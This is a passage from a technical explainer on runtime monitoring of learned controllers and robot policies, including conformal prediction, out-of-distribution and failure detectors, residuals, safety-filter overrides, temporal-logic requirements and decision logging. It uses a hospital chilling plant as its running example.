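Saying that the new score is "equally likely to have any rank" assumes that the scores are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of the 1,000 is equally probable. Independent cases from unchanging conditions are exchangeable, but readings taken every five minutes during one wet week are not, because neighbouring readings resemble one another. Drift also breaks the assumption. As dirt builds up on the cooling coils, the forecasts get worse, the new scores tend to rank near the top, and more than 1% exceed the threshold, but the calculation does not show that the guarantee no longer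 holds.

Even when the assumption holds, the 1% is an average. For a particular set of 999 calibration cases, the true rate will usually be between 0.5% and 1.7%. As with a calibrated probability, the rate can also be much higher than 1% on very humid days.

Adaptive versions repair part of the damage from drift by changing the working error rate after each result. A common rule is

αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ(α − eₜ),

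where eₜ is 1 if the latest measurement fell outside its range and 0 otherwise, and γ sets the size of the steps. With α = 0.01 and γ = 0.005, a miss lowers the working rate by 0.00495, which widens the next range, and a hit raises it by only 0.00005. The rate is stable only when there are 99 hits for every miss, so the long-run miss rate returns to 1% even while the coils get dirtier. But the ranges widen only after misses have occurred, and the rule needs the ground truth each time, which the hospital doesn't get if an operator overrides the setpoint. Three misses in a row would push the working rate below zero, and the rule would then give a range that covers every possible humidity. That is honest but no help to the controller.

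Other versions give more weight to calibration cases that resemble the current input. They can correct for a change in the mix of weather, but not for dirty coils, which change the right answer for the same weather.

Failure monitors often use conformal prediction to set their alarm threshold. Engineers calculate the failure score on runs that went well and choose the threshold so that at most a fraction α of future good runs will exceed it. This limits false alarms but doesn't guarantee anything about how many failures the monitor will miss.

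### The runway experiment

To measure how well these checks work, one has to run them on a model whose errors are known. The runway experiment, published in April 2026, did this with one monitor for each of the three questions. The researchers trained a small object detector on 6,410 synthetic images of 22 runways, generated with Google Earth Studio, after discarding the images outside the ODD. They used 1,458 images of five other runways for validation, because images of the same runway are so alike that splitting them between training and validation would have inflated the results. The test set had 2,212 images of 79 further runways, with one runway in each image, and included some images outside the ODD.

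The monitors ran in sequence. The ODD monitor checked the six position and attitude values, the input monitor checked the four image statistics, and the activation monitor applied a box check to the detector's last layer. The researchers counted an image as an error if the detector missed the runway or produced a false detection. They set a strict requirement for position, with the overlap between the predicted and true rectangles having to be at least 70% of the total area the two cover.

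Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues (2022), in *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*, had defined three metrics for such tests. In the runway experiment they are shares of all images:

- Safety Gain: the model was wrong and the monitor rejected the image.
- Residual Hazard: the model was wrong and the monitor accepted the image.
- Availability Cost: the model was right and the monitor rejected the image.

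Safety Gain and Residual Hazard add up to the model's error rate without a monitor. The original, more general definitions compare how safe the system will be with and without the monitor, so a missed pedestrian on the pavement can count for less than one in the road. Safety Gain can be negative if rejecting a correct output is dangerous, as when a car brakes hard in fast traffic. The simpler version treats every image the model gets wrong as equally bad and every rejection as safe.

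Without a monitor, 20.2% of the images produced errors. The three monitors together caught the errors on 9.7% of all images and missed those on 10.5%. They also rejected another 31.1% of all images, which had produced no errors. In the table, the first three columns of numbers come from the paper, and the last three are calculated from its figures. All values are percentages.

| Monitors | Safety Gain | Residual Hazard | Availability Cost | Images rejected | Errors caught | Error rate among accepted images |
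|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 20.2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 20.2 |
| ODD | 4.6 | 15.6 | 15.9 | 20.5 | 22.8 | 19.6 |
| Input | 4.1 | 16.1 | 15.0 | 19.1 | 20.3 | 19.9 |
| Activation | 4.0 | 16.2 | 6.6 | 10.6 | 19.8 | 18.1 |
| ODD and activation | 7.4 | 12.7 | 20.3 | 27.7 | 36.6 | 17.6 |
| All three | 9.7 | 10.5 | 31.1 | 40.8 | 48.0 | 17.7 |

The monitors caught 48% of the errors by rejecting 40.8% of the images, but rejecting the same share at random would catch about 40.8% of the errors. A pilot needs to know how far to trust the images that the monitors let through. The error rate among those images was 17.7%, only slightly lower than the 20.2% among all images.

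The input monitor alone was close to random, rejecting 19.1% of images and catching 20.3% of errors. The activation monitor caught almost as many errors (19.8%) while rejecting only 10.6% of images. Adding the input monitor to the other two didn't make the accepted images more reliable, because about 18% of the additional 13.1% of images it rejected were errors, the same share as among the images it accepted.

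The researchers conclude that the monitors complement one another, because the combined gain is nearly the sum of the individual gains. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because three monitors that rejected images independently and at random, at the same individual rates as these, would together catch 42.5% of the errors.

Some of these results make the ODD monitor look worse than it is, because its job is to reject images from outside the landing approach even when the model happens to get them right. The monitors were also deliberately simple, and better ones exist. The researchers call the loss of availability too high for safety-critical use. Still, the experiment shows why a catch rate should always be reported with the share of inputs the monitor rejects.

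### Whether unusual inputs are the right target

The input monitor's poor result is what Guérin and colleagues would have predicted. They argue that OOD detection has the wrong goal, because operators want to reject wrong answers and unusual inputs are only a proxy for wrong answers.

They also argue that nobody can say exactly where "unusual" begins. They brightened a classifier's test images in steps, and its accuracy fell from 93.7% to 80.4%, then 55.2%, then 37.9%. After the first step, the images already differed from the training data, but the model still classified about four in five correctly. Whether a monitor should reject such images depends on how well the model handles them, and a definition of "unusual" based only on the training data doesn't account for that.

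The other part would remain even with a perfect definition, because a model can be right on unusual inputs and wrong on ordinary ones. To measure this effect, the team simulated a flawless OOD detector, which was easy because they knew which images they had added. They tested it in 54 scenarios, combining 27 datasets with two networks. Some of the added images showed types of object the model had never learned, some had changes such as blur, and some had small alterations designed to fool it.

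With the unfamiliar objects, every rejection was correct, since a model can't correctly label an object from a class it wasn't trained on. But in more than half of those scenarios, the perfect detector still missed over 7% of the model's errors, because they occurred on ordinary images. With blurred or maliciously altered images, it missed more errors and also rejected many correct answers. The team then compared six real monitors, which ranked differently for spotting unusual inputs than for spotting errors.

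A perfect out-of-distribution (OOD) detector could catch a much smaller share of a model's errors in a working plant than in a benchmark, because unusual inputs are rarer in the plant. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 inputs are unusual, and that the model is wrong on 60% of those and 5% of the rest. It then makes 60 errors on unusual inputs and 495 on ordinary ones, so the detector catches only 11% of the errors.

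This seems right about how to evaluate monitors, but it doesn't follow that operators should remove their input checks. The second half of the runway experiment, reported in a paper Guérin co-wrote, shows why. The researchers applied five kinds of corruption, at three levels of severity, to the same 2,212 test images. They left the position data unchanged so that the ODD monitor couldn't help. The table gives four of the 15 results, as percentages of all images.

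| Corruption | Errors without a monitor | Input monitor: errors caught | Input monitor: correct images rejected | Activation monitor: errors caught | Activation monitor: correct images rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise, severe | 81.6 | 81.6 | 18.4 | 4.7 | 8.5 |
| Brightness, severe | 60.5 | 60.5 | 39.5 | 20.4 | 9.8 |
| Fog, severe | 29.3 | 28.1 | 66.6 | 8.0 | 9.0 |
| Frosted blur, medium | 38.6 | 6.0 | 13.4 | 6.2 | 10.8 |

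Under severe noise, the detector was wrong on four images in five. The input monitor caught every error by rejecting every image, which is the right response to a camera in that condition. The activation monitor caught 6% of the errors while rejecting 13% of the images, which is worse than chance. The researchers' explanation is that whatever disturbs the model also disturbs a monitor built on its activations. Another, simpler reason may be that the box check examines the activations behind each detected runway, so it may have nothing to examine if the noise hides the runway completely.

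This precaution also rejects usable images. The input monitor rejected nearly all the foggy images, although the detector still worked on 70.7% of them. The monitor can also miss degraded images, since the four image statistics barely reflected frosted blur at the medium level.

The best argument for an input check is that it is independent of the model, which makes it hard to disable. It keeps working when the model's activations have become meaningless, and it can reject an input that has no test results. The hospital could sensibly use a coarse check that catches a stuck humidity sensor or weather far outside the training data, with limits wide enough that it seldom interferes on ordinary days. Errors on ordinary days need a different monitor, and the team should judge both monitors by the errors they catch.

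### Failure detectors for robots

Researchers now test these signals most often on VLA models, partly because these models fail often. *SAFE* reports success rates of 80–90% on tasks a model was trained on and 30–60% on new ones. Each failure also has a clear outcome, such as a dropped cup, that researchers can label.

*SAFE*'s detector feeds the activations of the model's final layer to a small network with one or two layers, which gives a failure score at every step. The researchers trained it on successful and failed runs, each labelled only with its final outcome. In simulation, its two versions had average AUCs of 0.77 and 0.78 on held-out tasks, against 0.74 for the best other method, and it added less than a millisecond to each decision.

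The alarm threshold comes from conformal prediction on successful runs, and it varies over the course of a run. The guarantee on false alarms holds only if new runs are exchangeable with the calibration runs. But the calibration runs came from familiar tasks and the test runs from unfamiliar ones, so the guarantee doesn't strictly apply to the unfamiliar tasks, where an operator would most want it.

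Later tests suggest that the detector itself is also sensitive to the setting. In *Progress Probes $P^2$*, Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues (2026) retrained it on a newer model and measured how well it separated the moments after a failure from all others. Its two versions had AUCs of 0.87 and 0.80 on held-out tasks in simulation, but 0.60 and 0.51 on a real robot arm, barely better than guessing.

The paper's own method estimates how much of the task remains. During training, the target is 1 at the start of a successful run and falls steadily to 0 at the end, and a linear formula is fitted to predict it from the activations. In operation, the monitor compares this estimate with the share that would remain at that point in a successful run of average length. If the estimate is still 0.9 half a minute into a one-minute task, the robot is probably stuck. The method needs no recorded failures,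 and on the real arm it had an AUC of 0.81 on held-out tasks.

That is a large difference, but it rests on only 120 runs, 20 for each of six tasks. On pouring coffee beans, the AUC was 0.26 when the researchers trained the probe on all six tasks and 0.84 when they held that task out. More relevant training data shouldn't make a method so much worse, so the numbers for individual tasks are probably very uncertain. Warnings also came late. In simulation, the probe flagged failures after 60% of the run on average, and with the threshold set to allow 5% false alarms, it caught 64% of failures by the end. In a 30-second task, the average warning would come at 18 seconds, which may be too late to prevent a spill.

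*VLA-FAIL* (Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues, 2026) combines two signals and raises a flag if either exceeds its threshold. The first is the Mahalanobis distance of the last-layer activations from the training data. These robot models start each calculation from random noise, which would make the distance vary at random, so the monitor uses the same noise every time. The second signal is the consistency between consecutive plans, which overlap because the model plans a sequence of movements, carries out the first few and then plans again. The monitor measures how much the plans differ in the overlap and divides by how far the arm is moving. It averages the result over time because a single change of plan is normal.

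On six real tasks with two robot models, neither signal was reliable alone. In a kitchen task, consistency separated failures from successes almost perfectly for one model, while the distance did much worse. Jerky, confused movements show up as inconsistency. When a robot keeps repeating the same failed grasp, its plans stay consistent, so the distance tends to be the better signal.

Most of these detectors assess only the current situation. *ReAP* (Liu, Qing and colleagues, 2026) also estimates what the robot's next movements will lead to before it makes them. The researchers first train a detector to recognise failure from camera images, then train a second network to predict how the detector's internal representation will change if the robot carries out its plan. When they substituted a plan from a different run of the same task, the second network's balanced accuracy (the average of the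 share of failures caught and the share of successes left alone) fell from 0.76 to 0.67, which shows that the network uses the plan.

On average across four simulated settings, the combined monitor had a balanced accuracy of 0.80 and raised its first alarm 41% of the way through failed runs, counting a missed failure as 100%. For the simpler version of *SAFE*'s detector, the averages calculated from the same results are 0.70 and 59%. On three real tasks, the difference in balanced accuracy was smaller, at 0.80 against 0.75. A balanced accuracy of 0.80 might mean that a monitor catches 80% of failures and stops 20% of good runs. If the robot seldom fails, most of that monitor's alarms would be false.

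The detectors differ in what an operator has to supply. The added times below were measured on different graphics cards, so they are only roughly comparable.

| Detector | Signal | Recorded failures needed | Added time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| *SAFE* | Activations | Yes | Under 1 ms |
| Bhardwaj and colleagues | Activations, compared with elapsed time | No | 0.03 ms |
| Seligmann and colleagues | Activations and overlap of plans | No | 1–3 ms |
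| Liu and colleagues | Camera images and the planned movement | Yes | About 14 ms |

A factory that buys a robot may not have access to its model's activations. *ActProbe* (2026) uses only the size of the robot's planned movements and their consistency over time. This method is easier to retrofit, but a robot that makes a smooth, confident mistake will appear to be working normally.

Seligmann and colleagues acknowledge a similar blind spot in their own monitor. If a robot confidently stops halfway, or neatly puts away the wrong object, its activations and plans can both look normal. The Sentinel monitor, described in the thesis *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026), tries to catch such cases by combining a consistency check with a separate vision-language model, which is given the video and asked whether the task is progressing. This model can also be wrong, and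 it is far slower than a distance calculation. For some tasks a physical measurement would be simpler, such as weighing the bin to check whether the part is in it.

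## Signals from the physical process

A scale under a robot's parts bin measures what happened to the part, so its reading doesn't depend on which model moved the arm. Physical measurements like this also show whether an unusual input caused harm, which a check on the inputs can't show.

Lin, Dutta and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems in Out-of-Distribution Scenarios*, trained a small neural network to balance a pole on a moving cart, then changed gravity or the pole's length or mass. With many of the new settings, the cart and pole moved in ways that were rare in training, but the pole stayed within 12 degrees of vertical and the cart stayed near the centre. A monitor that rejected unfamiliar inputs would have stopped those runs unnecessarily. Stronger gravity, however, did cause more failures.

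A model's errors can be harmless. *Statistical Analysis and Runtime Monitoring for an AI-based Autonomous Centerline Tracking System* (He and Schumann, 2024) examines two networks that estimate an aircraft's position on a runway from camera images. One had a small bias on one side of the centreline, and the other made large errors on the opposite side. Both performed satisfactorily in full simulated runs because the steering controller tolerated their errors.

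The hospital's humid afternoon may have been the opposite case, with ordinary inputs and a harmful setpoint.

### Residuals

A residual is the difference between a measured value and its expected value. The simplest residual subtracts the commanded value from the measured one, and it was zero on the humid afternoon. A more useful residual takes its expected value from a physical model or an independent sensor.

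Suppose that when the hospital's cooling coil is clean and airflow is normal, air leaves it with a dew point about 2 °C above the water temperature. Water at 7 °C should then give a dew point of about 9 °C. If the measured dew point is 10.5 °C, the residual is 1.5 °C. The reading is still below the 11 °C at which the dew-point monitor raises a flag, but the coil no longer works as it did when engineers collected the training data, so the controller's setpoints may soon be too warm.

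A nonzero residual shows that the plant has changed. On the humid afternoon, however, the residual would have been zero, because water at 11 °C gave a dew point of 13 °C, as the physical model predicts. To check the command itself, the engineers could compare the controller's forecast of the theatre's humidity with the humidity measured an hour later, or measure how close the theatre is to its limit.

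Feedback makes residuals harder to find because it removes the difference between command and measurement. *A model-free control strategy for an experimental greenhouse* (2014) simulated a 50% loss in heating effectiveness on a February night. The controller compensated, and the average temperature was within 0.2 °C of the 18 °C target, so monitoring the temperature alone would have missed the fault.

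The size of a controller's corrections can reveal a fault. In *Fault Detection in HVAC Systems Using Model-Based Feedforward Control*, Salsbury and Diamond use a physical model to calculate the valve position that a healthy air handler would need. An ordinary feedback loop adds a correction, which should stay near zero if the model is accurate. The monitor raises an alarm if either the correction or the temperature error exceeds a threshold for 30 minutes.

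Salsbury and Diamond tested this on a simulated air handler, based on one in a San Francisco office building, over 12 hours. When they halved the heating coil's capacity, the correction revealed the fault all day, while the temperature error disappeared for part of it. When they made a closed cooling valve leak 20% of its full flow, the correction exceeded its threshold at low demand but not at high demand, when the coil needed the extra water. Late in the day the valve command was already at zero and couldn't fall further, so the correction stopped showing the fault, but the air was now too cold and the temperature error triggered the alarm. Each signal therefore revealed a fault at times when the other didn't. The thresholds were set on a fault-free run of the same 12 hours, so the test doesn't show how many false alarms would occur on other days.

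When an actuator reaches its limit, the hidden error appears all at once, which is dangerous. This can happen to pilots when ice builds up on a wing. The US aviation regulator, in guidance quoted in AINonline's *As winter nears, turn off autopilot in icing* (2009), warns that an autopilot can mask the effect of the ice until its motors run out of power. The autopilot then disconnects abruptly, and the pilot has to handle a sudden deflection of the controls. In one accident, an aircraft went out of control after ice accumulated, and the NTSB listed the pilot's failure to disconnect the autopilot every ten minutes as a contributing factor.

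The hospital's engineers can watch for the same build-up. If the chillers now run at 95% of capacity under a load that used to need 70%, the water may still be at its setpoint, but little capacity remains for a hotter day. The engineers can also copy the pilot's test by fixing a valve's position during a quiet hour and checking whether the temperature settles where the model predicts. Such tests are sometimes necessary because passive observation can't always detect a biased sensor, according to BPA's *Self Correcting HVAC Controls* (2009).

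A second sensor may reveal the bias without a test. Castro, Schein and colleagues (2003), in *Results from Simulation and Laboratory Testing of Air Handling Unit*, made a supply-air sensor read 2.8 °C too high, so the air handler overcooled the air. The sensor's reading then differed from that of another sensor upstream by about 5.0 °C, compared with 2.5 °C in an identical healthy unit. The outdoor-air damper also opened further than in the healthy unit, but only once the day warmed up, because a little outdoor air was enough to hide the fault in the cold morning.

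### Counting overrides

Another useful difference is between what the AI requested and what a protective limit allowed. When the hospital's controller outputs 4 °C and the PLC raises it to 6 °C, that difference is 2 °C. Roboticists call such a limit a safety filter. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook on training controllers by trial and error, treats disagreement between the proposed and executed actions as an important failure signal.

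A good safety filter can hide a failing AI from anyone who monitors only outcomes. In *SAFTER* (2026), a learned controller for robot navigation succeeded in 99.7% of runs with its safety filter on and 95.1% with it off. At those rates, an observer would see about three failures in 1,000 runs with the filter on, although the controller would fail about 49 times on its own. If the controller got worse, the filter might correct the extra errors until one occurred that it couldn't correct.

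The hospital's controller makes 288 decisions a day. If the PLC normally overrides three of them but overrides 40 after an update, the override rate has risen from 1% to 14%. The water still stays between 6 and 12 °C, so no temperature alarm sounds. The size of the corrections also matters. A correction from 5.9 °C to 6 °C may be due to rounding, but one from 2 °C to 6 °C suggests a serious error.

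A low override count is much weaker evidence. The PLC would not have overridden the 11 °C setpoint, which was within its limits, and a controller that output 11.9 °C all day would trigger no overrides. Training can also lower the count. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) describes robot controllers that trained with their safety filter switched on and learned to avoid unnecessary overrides. That is good design, but it means an operator can't conclude from a lower count that the new version would be safer without the filter.

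Overrides can also cause further errors. *Intervention-Robust VLA* (2026) points out that an intervention can push a robot into situations missing from its training data. A run of overrides on one task may therefore come from a single bad decision followed by poor recoveries. Operators should look at how overrides cluster as well as how many there are.

Tighter limits make the count more informative. Many robots have limits set by what the hardware can withstand, and a model can behave very strangely before the robot reaches them. *How VLAs Fail Differently* (2026) instead uses conformal prediction to set limits on a robot's joints from recorded demonstrations. These limits covered 97.9% of held-out demonstration data. The remaining 2.1% is a rough estimate of how often normal movement will be flagged.

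### Stating requirements over time

The distance to a safety limit is useful only if someone has stated the limit exactly, including how long the plant may spend beyond it. Signal temporal logic (STL) is a language for stating such limits. It combines comparisons such as "the temperature is at most 12 °C" with time operators, mainly □ ("always") and ◇ ("eventually"). A subscript gives the period, so ◇[0,10] means "at some point in the next ten minutes".

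Let T be the hospital's water temperature and S its setpoint. An engineer might require that the water is never above 12 °C, and that the plant corrects any excursion of more than 1 °C from the setpoint within ten minutes:

- □ (T ≤ 12)
- □ (|T − S| > 1 → ◇[0,10] |T − S| ≤ 1)

STL also gives each requirement a robustness value, which measures how far the plant is from violating it. The value is positive when the plant meets the requirement and negative when it doesn't. For a single comparison, its size is the distance to the limit. "Always" takes the smallest value over the period because the condition must hold at every moment, and "eventually" takes the largest because the condition needs to hold only once.

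Suppose three readings, five minutes apart, are 10.4, 11.1 and 11.7 °C. Their distances from 12 °C are 1.6, 0.9 and 0.3 °C, so the robustness value of the first requirement is 0.3 °C. A yes-or-no alarm at 12 °C would not have gone off. But the margin has shrunk by 1.3 °C in ten minutes, and at that rate the water will pass 12 °C in a little over two minutes. A warning set for margins below 1 °C would have gone off at the second reading, about seven minutes before the projected violation.

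For this requirement, an ordinary alarm set at 11 °C would do the same job. Robustness is more useful for requirements that involve time, where it isn't obvious how to set an earlier alarm. The second requirement allows an excursion as long as the gap between T and S returns to 1 °C or less within ten minutes. Here is one that does:

| Minute | Gap (°C) | 1 − gap | Largest value in the next ten minutes |
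|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 5 | 1.6 | −0.6 | 0.2 |
| 10 | 1.3 | −0.3 | 0.7 |
| 15 | 0.8 | 0.2 | |
| 20 | 0.3 | 0.7 | |

The smallest number in the last column is 0.2, so the plant met the requirement with 0.2 °C to spare. Robustness here measures temperature, not time, so this number doesn't show that the correction came at the last permitted minute.

For a learned controller, the requirement would also have to allow more time after a setpoint change. It works well with a fixed setpoint, but if the controller sensibly lowers the setpoint from 11 to 7 °C, the water is immediately 4 °C above it. A plant that takes 15 minutes to cool the water would then violate the requirement.

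Combining quantities with different units also needs care. For the pole on the cart, Lin and colleagues use the smaller of two margins, 12 minus the angle in degrees and 2.4 minus the distance from the centre. When the cart is at the centre, the combined value stays at 2.4 until the pole leans more than 9.6 degrees, so it doesn't register the first 80% of the fall. Dividing each margin by its limit would fix this.

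### Forecasting a violation

At minute 5 in the table, nobody could tell whether the plant would correct the excursion in time. Predictive monitoring tries to answer such questions early by forecasting the next readings and calculating the robustness of that forecast. The monitor then subtracts an allowance for forecast error and raises a flag if the result is below zero.

Suppose the forecast for the hospital's water is 10.9, 11.2 and 11.4 °C, which leaves a predicted margin of 0.6 °C below 12 °C. If past forecasts overestimated the margin by at most 0.8 °C in 90% of cases, the cautious estimate is 0.6 − 0.8 = −0.2 °C, and the monitor raises a flag even though every forecast value is below 12 °C. In a simulated city that Feng (2025) describes in *Runtime Safety for AI-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems*, an ordinary STL monitor missed 267 violations of requirements such as air-quality limits,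 and one that allowed for forecast uncertainty missed 189.

The forecasting model may fail in unfamiliar conditions, which is when operators need it most. To address this, Lin and colleagues set the allowance with adaptive conformal prediction, which widens it after each miss. They also save the cases with large forecast errors and train an additional model on them. The monitor then uses whichever model best matches the current movement. The original model is still needed because the additional one was better at the corners of a track but worse on the straights.

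The researchers tested the monitor on two simulated cars with learned controllers, and it forecast five time steps ahead. The first was a small car in a square hallway that had to stay at least 0.3 m from the walls. It steered using 21 laser range measurements, and they created unfamiliar conditions by removing up to five of these or adding noise. The second was a race car whose controller had trained with one other vehicle on the track and faced up to five in the test. The table shows results for the hardest conditions. Recall is the share of violations that the monitor flagged in advance, and precision is the share of flags that were correct.

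| Method (recall / precision) | Small car, five measurements missing | Small car, strongest noise | Race car, up to five other vehicles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast with no allowance | 0.48 / 1.00 | 0.79 / 0.97 | 0.82 / 0.71 |
| Ordinary conformal | 0.56 / 0.85 | 0.90 / 0.79 | 0.90 / 0.67 |
| Robust conformal | 0.45 / 0.87 | 0.63 / 0.87 | 0.77 / 0.71 |
| Adaptive conformal | 0.56 / 0.92 | 0.96 / 0.61 | 0.97 / 0.54 |
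| Adaptive conformal with retraining | 0.94 / 0.76 | 0.98 / 0.79 | 0.98 / 0.59 |

The full method caught at least 94% of violations in all three conditions and gave warnings an average of 4.75 to 4.93 steps ahead, out of a maximum of five. On the race car, about two in five flags were still false alarms.

The comparison with robust conformal prediction, the closest earlier method, is hard to interpret. That method enlarges the allowance used in ordinary conformal prediction to cover a limited change in conditions, so its bound should hold at least as often. Yet in familiar conditions on the small car, its bound held at only 41% of steps, compared with 92% for the ordinary method. Lin and colleagues attribute this to conditions changing by more than the robust method permits, but that doesn't explain why the larger allowance did worse.

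Retraining made the biggest difference when range measurements were missing, raising recall from 0.56 to 0.94. But it requires recorded examples of the new condition, so the last row shows performance only after the monitor has encountered that condition. The row above better indicates how a monitor would perform on a first encounter. The training examples also included crashes, which are easy to collect in a simulator but not in a hospital or on a road.

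The recall of 0.56 is consistent with the guarantee of adaptive conformal prediction, which limits how often the forecast bound fails across all time steps, with a target of 10% here. If 50 of 1,000 steps come just before a collision, the monitor could miss all 50 violations without breaking the guarantee, because the bound may fail at 100 steps.

The guarantee is also weak over short periods. With the experiment's settings, the bound can fail at up to 10% of steps plus 21 more. That is 20.5% of steps over 200 steps, the longest run of the small car, and 94% over 25 steps.

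*Localized Conformal Safety Monitoring with Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (2026) limits the more relevant quantity, the probability of missing an unsafe trajectory, but its guarantee requires calibration data from the same conditions as the new data. An operator can therefore have a limit on missed hazards in familiar conditions, or a long-run average that still holds when conditions change, but neither method provides both.

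### What the monitor takes for granted

Lin and colleagues gave their monitor the exact positions of the car and every obstacle, even while the controller's own range measurements were failing. A real car would have to estimate those positions, perhaps from the same faulty sensor. In *Vision-Based Runtime Monitoring under Varying Specifications using Semantic Latent Representations* (2026), Hoxha, Schön and colleagues show how a monitor can work from camera images instead. They train a network to estimate the robustness of basic requirements, such as keeping a safe distance over the last few seconds, and use conformal prediction to calculate a lower bound on each robustness value.

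Operators can then combine those requirements with "and" or "or" without retraining or recalibrating the monitor. This works because the combined robustness is always the smallest or largest of the individual values, so its error can't exceed the largest individual error. In a test with pedestrians at a crossroads, these bounds were up to four times tighter over long periods than bounds built from an estimate at each moment. Both versions achieved their promised coverage on real driving data from Waymo, the robotaxi company. But the monitor only assesses what has already happened, and its guarantee holds only if new drives resemble the calibration drives.

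A monitor that relies on the AI's own output is a more serious problem, and it's easy to overlook in a list of formal requirements. One of He and Schumann's rules is that an aircraft near the right edge of the runway must not point further right for too long, for example more than ten seconds. The position and heading come from the neural network being monitored. If the network places the aircraft on the centreline when it is near the edge, the aircraft will appear to obey the rule. Some of their other rules use a separate navigation signal, such as GPS, that could be used to check the network's output, although they don't treat that signal as verified.

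When there is no reliable second source, the monitor can use the worst value that the sensor's error allows. *Runtime Safety Filtering for Learned Small UAS Separation Policies under GNSS Degradation* (2026) does this for small drones with poor satellite positioning by giving the learned controller a worst-case view of the surrounding traffic. The drones then slow down earlier and more often, sometimes unnecessarily. In the hospital, if the water sensor can read up to 0.5 °C too low, a reading of 11.7 °C could mean 12.2 °C, so the 0.3 °C margin no longer shows that the plant meets its requirement.

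Even with perfect sensors, a monitor can't detect a problem that its requirements don't cover. On the humid afternoon, the plant met both STL requirements with a robustness of 1 °C, because neither covers humidity.

Software can suggest missing requirements by learning STL rules from recorded behaviour. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Conformalized Signal Temporal Logic Inference under Covariate Shift*, also adjust the learned rules for differences between the training data and operating conditions. But a rule learned from records may describe a habit rather than a safety limit. The hospital kept its water at 7 °C for years, so software might learn that the water must never exceed 8 °C, which would rule out most of the energy savings the controller was meant to achieve. An engineer still has to decide which rules matter for safety.

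Testing the whole system can also reveal a missing requirement. In tests at different times of day, He and Schumann found that their taxiing system performed worse after 2 p.m., when the aircraft cast a shadow on the runway. The network had been trained only on images from 9 a.m. They added a rule that the system may operate only between 9 a.m. and 2.30 p.m., which a monitor can check with a clock.

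## What to log so that a decision can be reconstructed

Engineers can't rerun the hospital's humid afternoon the way researchers can rerun a simulated runway, so they can investigate the 11 °C setpoint only from what the plant recorded at the time. The log won't protect the operating theatres that day. Cruz (2026), in *AI Runtime Infrastructure*, makes the same point about software agents: recording a failure gives insight into it but doesn't restore correct operation. A good log does let the engineers find the cause before the next humid day, but they have to choose its fields before they know which decision will matter.

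### From questions to fields

An investigator will ask what the system sensed, which version made the decision, what it output, what the equipment did, who or what intervened, and what happened next. Answering each question requires a few fields in the log.

To show what the system sensed, the record needs both the raw sensor readings and the values the model received after preprocessing. Preprocessing converts units, rescales numbers and fills gaps. Naveed and colleagues list wrong formats and pipeline bugs among the causes of bad predictions. Suppose a replacement humidity sensor sends 0.78 for air at 78% humidity, but the preprocessing code expects a percentage. The model then receives a humidity of 0.78% and chooses warm water. An engineer who sees only the raw 0.78 may read it as 78% and blame the model.

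The version covers the model file, the preprocessing code and the configuration, such as the PLC's limits of 6 and 12 °C. A supplier can change a file and forget to update its version number, so a hash is better evidence. A hash is a short string calculated from the file's contents, and it changes whenever they do. aai-institute's *Record-Keeping*, an engineering guide to the EU's logging rules, also recommends unique identifiers for datasets and training runs, so that engineers can trace a bad output back to the training data. Engineers call this history the model's lineage. *AI Application Operations* (Jönsson, Tiger and colleagues, 2026) treats it as non-negotiable when an organisation must defend its use of AI in a regulated setting.

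The log should record each output with its stated confidence and any alternatives the system considered. If the component draws its outputs at random, the log should also include the seed, the number that starts the random sequence.

Logs often leave out the people involved. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that logging inputs, outputs, times, versions and errors is not enough, because many serious failures come from confusion over roles, delegation and oversight. If the dew-point alarm sounds and the setpoint stays at 11 °C, the log should show whether the operator never saw the alarm or checked the theatre and decided to wait.

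### One complete record

The record below is for the humid afternoon, with invented values. In this example, the hospital has fitted the dew-point monitor, and the controller scores several candidate setpoints and picks the warmest one that has at least a 0.90 probability of keeping the theatres within their limits.

| Question | Field | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Which decision? | Number and times | 12 August, decision 173; inputs read at 14:20:00.2, setpoint sent at 14:20:00.9; clock within 0.1 s of the reference |
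| What did it sense? | Raw readings | Outdoor air 31.0 °C, 78% relative humidity; return water 13.4 °C; cooling load 1,450 kW; two chillers ready; all readings under 10 s old |
| | After preprocessing | The same values, rescaled; no gaps filled |
| Which version decided? | Software | Model 3.2 with its hash; preprocessing 1.8; configuration 41 |
| | Random seed | None (deterministic model) |
| What did it output? | Setpoint and probability | 11.0 °C; 0.90 |
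| | Rejected alternatives | 9.0 °C, 0.95; 7.0 °C, 0.98 |
| | Monitor results | ODD check passed; input check passed |
| What did the plant do? | Command in force | 11.0 °C from 14:20:01; source: learned controller; PLC made no correction |
| | Measured effect | Dew point after the cooling coil above 11 °C from 14:31 |
| Who or what intervened? | Alarm | Dew-point flag at 14:35; duty operator acknowledged it at 14:36 |
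| | Override | 7.0 °C at 14:38; source: duty operator; reason: theatres getting humid |
| What followed? | Outcome | Highest theatre humidity 58% at 14:54, limit 60%; correctness of the 11 °C setpoint unknown because of the override |

The rejected alternatives are especially useful here. The controller rated 7 °C as safer but chose 11 °C because its rule allows a one-in-ten chance of breaching the limits. The engineers can ask whether that rule is too lax and whether the 0.90 estimate was accurate. If the log had recorded only the chosen setpoint, they would probably have examined only the model.

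Although the theatres stayed within their limits, counting decision 173 as correct would credit the model with the operator's work.

The information in the last five rows didn't exist when the controller sent its setpoint. The logging software should add it as new entries with the same decision number and leave the original entry unchanged, so that nobody can later confuse the data the controller had at 14:20 with what people learned by 14:54.

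### What a plant historian leaves out

A historian usually stores a time, a value and a quality code for each signal. For the hospital's setpoint, it would hold 11.0 °C at 14:20 and 7.0 °C at 14:38. Those two rows don't show that a model set the first value and a person set the second. The model's version, processed inputs, confidence and rejected setpoints aren't plant signals, so the historian doesn't store them unless an engineer adds fields for them.

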